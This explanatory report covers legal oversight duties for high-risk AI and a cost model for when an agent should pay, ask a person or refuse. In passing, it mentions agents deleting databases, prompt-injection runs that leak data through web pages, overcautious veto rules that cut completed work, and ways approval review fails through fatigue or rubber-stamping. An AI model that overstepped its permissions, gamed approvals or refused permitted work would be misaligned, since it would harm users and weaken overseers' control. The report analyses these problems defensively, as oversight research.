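The AI Act's oversight duties apply even if a person makes every final decision. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that reviewers can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output and stay aware of automation bias. Deployers must choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For remote biometric identification, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum uses.

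These duties concern what reviewers are able to do. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires a deployer to measure how many wrong decisions its reviewers catch, although experiments have found that trained people with full authority still miss many. A deployer could meet the wording with a good training course and never run a seeded-error test. Article 14 does require that people can oversee the system "effectively", so a regulator could argue that untested oversight falls short, but the Act sets no minimum catch rate.

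### What the person affected can learn

In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used in an automated assessment of her credit. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused her a contract worth €10 a month because of the assessment, which was carried out by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, the court held, because neither is concise and intelligible. Showing how different personal data would have changed the result might be acceptable.

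For example, a lender might tell an applicant that she would have qualified with two more years at her current address. To say this honestly, the lender must rerun the assessment with only that fact changed, using the original inputs and the same version of the model. To meet the right to an explanation, a company therefore needs, in practice, to keep much of the record that Article 12 leaves out. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

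That right comes from the GDPR and applies only if the decision counts as automated under Article 22. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person made "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An applicant rejected by a recruiter who had read the ranking could request this explanation even if the recruiter was meaningfully involved. Article 86 applies only if EU law doesn't already provide the same right and the decision has significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

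US lenders have worked for decades under a more specific rule, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, such as a short credit history, and stating only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

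That is narrower than the Austrian ruling in one way, because the applicant may not learn what would have changed the result. But it is easier to check, because with a simple scoring formula the lender can calculate which factors lowered the applicant's score most. A language model's own account of its reasons can't safely replace that calculation. Lenders must also generally keep records of consumer applications for 25 months, more than four times the AI Act's minimum for logs.

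Colorado's legislature passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, delayed its start to June 2026, and then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The narrower replacement applies from 1 January 2027. It drops many of the original law's risk management requirements and mainly requires notice, an explanation after an adverse decision, a chance to correct wrong data, and human review where commercially reasonable.

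### Reversing an output and undoing a decision

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that a reviewer be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output and stop the system safely. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring reversibility, but reversing an output may not undo its effects. The German branch's recruiter can move a wrongly rejected applicant back to the top of the list, but the applicant still does not get the job if someone else has already signed the contract. Stopping the system would prevent it from ranking more applicants but would not help those it had already ranked.

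Other provisions relate to reversing decisions but do not require it. A provider that discovers its system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, but need not find and reverse the decisions the system has already influenced. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. The assessment must cover what they will do if a risk materialises, including how people can complain. A careful deployer could add a plan for reversing wrong decisions, but the article that requires the assessment does not require the deployer to test that plan.

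Some laws require recovery tests for data and computer systems. Under Article 32 of the GDPR, organisations must, where appropriate to the risk, be able to restore access to personal data promptly after an incident and regularly test their security measures. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and other financial firms to test their backup and restoration procedures periodically. Such tests would have helped the companies whose agents deleted their databases. But a bank could pass them all without knowing how to trace 500 people it had wrongly refused a loan, reopen their applications and compensate those who had borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate.

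## When should a system act, ask a person or refuse?

The wholesaler has to decide which invoices its agent can pay alone, which a person should check first and which the agent shouldn't pay at all. It can compare the expected cost of each choice, starting from six numbers.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | Probability that the payment is wrong | 2% |
| *r* | Chance that the wholesaler reverses a wrong payment in time | 90% |
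| *k* | Cost of reversing it | $100 |
| *H* | Harm if the wrong payment stands | $10,000 |
| *d* | Share of wrong payments that a reviewer catches | 80% or 13.6% |
| *c* | Cost of one review | $5 |

These figures are illustrative, apart from the 13.6%, which is the share of dangerous commands that testers stopped in Anthropic's study of permission prompts. The expected cost of one wrong payment is

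*L* = *rk* + (1 − *r*)*H* = 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $10,000 = $1,090

Reviewing a payment before it goes out saves *q* × *d* × *L* on average, so review pays when that amount exceeds *c*.

| | Reviewer catches 80% | Reviewer catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| The wholesaler can reverse 90% of wrong payments | $17 | $3 |
| The wholesaler can't reverse any | $160 | $27 |

At $5 a review, the weaker reviewer is worth paying for when no errors are reversible, but not when most are. Improving that reviewer would be worth much more, about $133 for each irreversible payment.

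By the same rule, the wholesaler should review any payment whose chance of being wrong exceeds *c*/(*dL*). For reversible payments, that threshold is 0.6% with the better reviewer and 3.4% with the weaker one, so the wholesaler should send fewer payments to a reviewer who misses more errors.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a simpler threshold by assuming the person never makes a mistake. Their system hands a decision to a person when the system's chance of being right is below 1 − *c*/*L*, or 99.5% here. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) drops that assumption for a case in which a more senior decision-maker redoes the work. At the agent's last step, the threshold is the senior's chance of being right minus *c*/*L*. If the senior is right 97% of the time, the agent should finish the job itself whenever it is more than about 96.5% sure.

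### Good payments that reviewers reject

Reviewers also stop payments that were right. If they reject a share *f* of the good payments and each rejection costs *w*, review pays only when

*q* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *q*) × *f* × *w*

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake. Its 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an AI agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent has copied raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know where the file's contents came from.

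Each volunteer used one of four approval screens. The last column below applies the results to the invoice example, assuming reviewers' time costs $1 a minute and each good payment they reject costs $50.

| Screen | Bad requests stopped | Good requests rejected | Median time | Net saving per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds | $5.50 |
| Exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds | $7.10 |
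| Details, user's instructions and full log in time order | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds | $7.90 |
| Same facts, with the relevant events linked and their combined effect stated | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds | $9.00 |

The screens that stopped more bad requests also led people to reject more good ones. This matters because 49 of every 50 payments in the example are good. If rejecting a good payment costs more than about $122, none of the four screens saves more than it costs.

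The dollar figures are only a rough guide. Reviewers who see one bad request in 50 may be less suspicious than these volunteers, who saw one in two. The difference between the last two screens could also be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the change in bad approvals runs from a fall of 20 percentage points to a rise of 4.

### Pay, ask or refuse

The system can also refuse to pay, in which case it drops the proposed match and a clerk processes the invoice from scratch. Suppose refusing costs $50 whenever the match was right. The table compares the options for three groups from the earlier match-score example, assuming a reviewer who catches 80% of errors and rejects 1% of good payments.

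| Group of matches | Chance of being wrong | Pay | Ask | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.95 or more | 0.2% | **$2** | $6 | $50 |
| Score from 0.92 to 0.94 | 10% | $109 | **$27** | $45 |
| Same scores, with a near-identical name in the file | 70% | $763 | $158 | **$15** |

The Northgate match belongs to the last group. The 70% figure comes from only 30 past cases, but refusing would still be the cheapest option even if the true figure were 52%.

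When there is nobody to ask, as may happen at night, the agent should pay only if the match has at least an *L*/(*L* + *w*) chance of being right, which is 95.6% here. This is a form of Chow's rule, which *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) uses to decide when an agent should withhold its answer to a database question.

The agent should look for evidence that is easier to get before it asks a person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that lacks one piece of information and can either search for it or ask a busy person. The agent's best policy is to search until a set number of attempts have failed, then ask, and keep searching while it waits if another attempt is still worth the effort. For the wholesaler, comparing tax numbers takes almost no effort and would often make the question unnecessary.

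In *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) tested a rule for deciding whether to carry out, ask about or refuse written instructions for robots. A formula uses a language model's answers to estimate the probability that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe. The software then chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. The loss is 20 points for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 5 for carrying out an ambiguous one and 4 for refusing a clear one. Asking has a loss of 1 if the instruction is clear, 2 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is ambiguous.

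Suppose a robot receives an instruction that is 90% likely to be clear. If the other 10% is the chance that the instruction is ambiguous, the robot loses 0.5 points on average by carrying it out and 0.9 by asking, so it should go ahead. If the other 10% is the chance that the instruction is dangerous, it loses 2 points on average by carrying it out and 1.1 by asking, so it should ask. A robot that used a single confidence threshold would make the same choice in both cases.

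Under the rule, the system chose to carry out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. On household tasks, its average loss was 0.28 points, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the same models without the rule, including when the prompt stated the penalties. In two new settings, a factory cell and a delivery robot, its loss was significantly lower in only half of the comparisons. No robot moved during the tests, and Derner chose the range of designs to compare after seeing test results. The rule also learned from 432 labelled examples that the prompted models did not have.

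A deployer could instead let the model decide when to ask, but models differ greatly in how readily they do so. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and let them act on it or hand the decision to a person. GPT-5-mini handed over half of its decisions when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. When the prompt said that an error was four times as bad as asking, GPT-5-mini made the better choice 76% of the time, up from 65%, and more reasoning raised that to 87%. These are small or older models, but ordinary software can apply the formula exactly, so there is little reason to leave the choice to any model.

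### Where the estimates come from

Provenance records provide the data needed to estimate *q*, *r* and *d*. To estimate *q* for near-identical names, the wholesaler needs the match score, the supplier records and the result for each past payment. For *r*, it needs to know when each error was discovered and whether the money was recovered. For *d*, it needs the result of each seeded-error test and what the approver's screen showed.

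If *q* is too low, the system skips reviews that would have been worth their cost. Suppose the agent estimates a 0.5% chance of error for a group of payments when the true chance is 2%. The estimate is just below the better reviewer's threshold, so the payments go out unchecked, at an extra cost of about $12 each. The opposite mistake, treating a 0.2% risk as 2%, wastes only about $3. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a consistent bias in either direction raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more.

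An average can hide such biases. The overall rate at which GPT-5-mini asked for help implied an expected accuracy of 80%, close to its actual 78%. But the implied figure was up to 38 percentage points too low on some loan decisions and up to 27 points too high on some decisions about toxic comments.

An untested *r* may also be wrong by enough to change the answer. *r* depends on somebody noticing the error in time and on the bank returning the money. If *r* is really 70% instead of 90%, *L* rises to $3,070 and even the reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors is worth $8 a payment. The answer changes when *r* is about 82%. If the wholesaler recovered the money in 45 of 50 tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. That range includes 82%, so even 50 tests might not settle the question.

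### What the sum leaves out

**Harms that shouldn't be priced.** A company that is legally required to offer human intervention must do so even if a review costs $5 and saves only $3. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) rules out any outside action when the agent doesn't know whether it has authority, but lets it ask for permission. It also allows separate limits on privacy loss, interruptions and questions, so that a gain in convenience can't offset a loss of privacy. Anthropic uses a fixed prohibition in Claude Code's auto mode, where the automated check is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The wholesaler can apply its prohibitions first and use the cost rule for the remaining decisions.

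**Rare catastrophes.** Suppose one kind of error would cost $50 million and has never occurred in 5,000 payments. That record is consistent with any error rate from zero to about 0.06%, so the expected cost per payment could be anywhere between zero and about $30,000. Even an accurate expected cost would be a poor guide if a single loss would bankrupt the company. A limit on how much the agent can pay in a day would help more, because it reduces the possible loss, *H*, and doesn't depend on knowing the error rate, *q*.

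**Costs to other people.** If the wholesaler's hiring software wrongly rejects an applicant, the company might lose $200 and the applicant $20,000. With a 2% error rate and a reviewer who catches 80% of errors, a $5 review saves the company an average of only $3.20, but it saves the applicant $320. The rule gives a fair answer only if *H* includes both losses. The estimate of *r* also tends to be too high in such cases, because many applicants never learn that there was an error. Only one of the 63 public sources on agents that Shi and DiFranzo examined clearly showed how an affected person could challenge an action.

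The rule treats each payment separately, but one bad index build can misdirect dozens. Catching one of them is then worth far more than *L*, if the wholesaler can use the records to find the shared cause and the other payments. If misses are independent, even a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors has a 95% chance of catching at least one of 20 such errors. But misses may not be independent, since a reviewer who never checks tax numbers could miss all 20.

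*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models a related problem, in which an unreviewed error spreads through later unreviewed actions. If errors don't spread, the lowest-cost policy is to review every action when the expected harm from an action exceeds the cost of reviewing it, and otherwise to review none. If errors do spread, the lowest-cost policy in the paper's example is to review about a fifth of actions, even when the expected harm is only about a third of the review cost. The example's parameters are invented, but it shows how a rule that ignores spreading can lead to too little review.

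### Fixed approval rules

Many published designs use fixed rules instead. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent consults a person when its confidence is below a threshold, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds a budget. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by reversibility and impact, then blocks the dangerous ones, allows the low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) ranks reversibility above its other four criteria because it "converts an error into a cost". Another criterion is whether a competent person has time to review the action before the deadline. If not, the organisation must either let the system act without approval of each action or not automate the action.

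A fixed rule doesn't need an estimate of *q*, so an overconfident model can't bypass it. But it can waste reviewers' time on small payments. In the invoice example, checking an irreversible $40 payment saves only 64 cents. Under the cost rule, an 80% reviewer should check irreversible payments only when the possible harm exceeds about $313. A fixed rule with a minimum amount near that figure would give almost the same results and be easier to apply.

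Requiring approval doesn't guarantee effective review. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve everything as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the policy allows. More requests can also make reviewers less reliable. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who is reliable for the first 25 requests and then tires. When the reviewer was sent all 125 test actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer was sent only the riskiest 64% of actions. The simulation assumes this fatigue, so it doesn't show where a real reviewer's limit lies.

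Evidence that fixed rules reduce harm is thin. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes 100 trial tasks for an early web-browsing agent. Without safeguards, the agent made 13 errors, eight of them easy to reverse. OpenAI then trained it to ask users before actions such as purchases and to refuse banking transactions, and estimated that asking cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. On a separate test, the agent asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. If the 90% refers to the number of harmful errors, users would have to catch about 98% of the harmful errors the agent asked them about. If they caught 13.6%, asking would stop only about one harmful error in eight.

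Kang and colleagues tested a stricter rule, which vetoes any change unless the software finds a reliable enough way to undo it. They tried it with six models on three kinds of simulated customer service. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations, and weaker models handling airline bookings gained the most. The strongest model did worse in all three kinds of service, and its score on retail tasks fell from 0.38 to 0.17. The scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm the veto prevented.

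A rule for when a system should act needs separate measures of harm prevented and work completed. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates this with two extreme policies. Never acting prevented all 100 forbidden effects but completed none of the 100 approved tasks, while always acting completed every task but prevented none of the forbidden effects.

Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs to see when a rule based on their reversibility classes would have required approval. In 1,209 ordinary runs, it would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule that requires it for everything except reads. It would have required approval for all 29 actions they could link to a successful attack, compared with 18 under the simpler rule. The whole difference came from treating web pages as a possible way to leak data. Nobody answered the approval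 requests in this replay, so it can't show whether either rule would have prevented harm.

The clearest measured benefit comes from using provenance to block actions automatically. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which data went into each file and compares the result with the user's instructions. In staged attacks on one agent, blocking whatever the monitor flagged or couldn't verify cut the share of forbidden effects that took place from 43.3% to 5.0%, with little loss of legitimate work. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* offers options besides blocking, such as narrowing an agent's permissions or deferring an action, but it tests only the core software and leaves a trial with live agents for later.

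### When the properties conflict

Making an action reversible can remove the review that would have revealed a problem. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, saving a copy before certain file changes made them restorable, so the rule no longer required the system to ask a person about them. This removed one request from the ordinary runs and 14 from runs in which someone had planted malicious instructions. Each of those 14 requests would have given a reviewer a chance to notice an attack.

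The wholesaler faces the same conflict with payments. If it stops reviewing them because it can reverse 90% of errors, fewer people will look for errors and *r* may fall. If *r* fell to 60%, review by the better approver would save $65 a payment instead of $17. The wholesaler should therefore measure *r* again after it removes a review.

More detailed records can also make review harder. When Hossain and colleagues showed volunteers the user's instructions and a full log as well as the exact details of the action, the median review time rose from 23 to 39 seconds, and volunteers rated the work as more demanding. Reviewers need a short selection from the record, with links to the rest.

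Efficient routing leaves little evidence for checking the agent's confidence, because nobody reviews the payments it makes alone. If it makes 4,000 of those a month, checking a random 1% to keep *q* up to date would cost $200 a month. Each check might cost more than it saves on that payment, but over several months the checks would show whether the threshold still makes sense.
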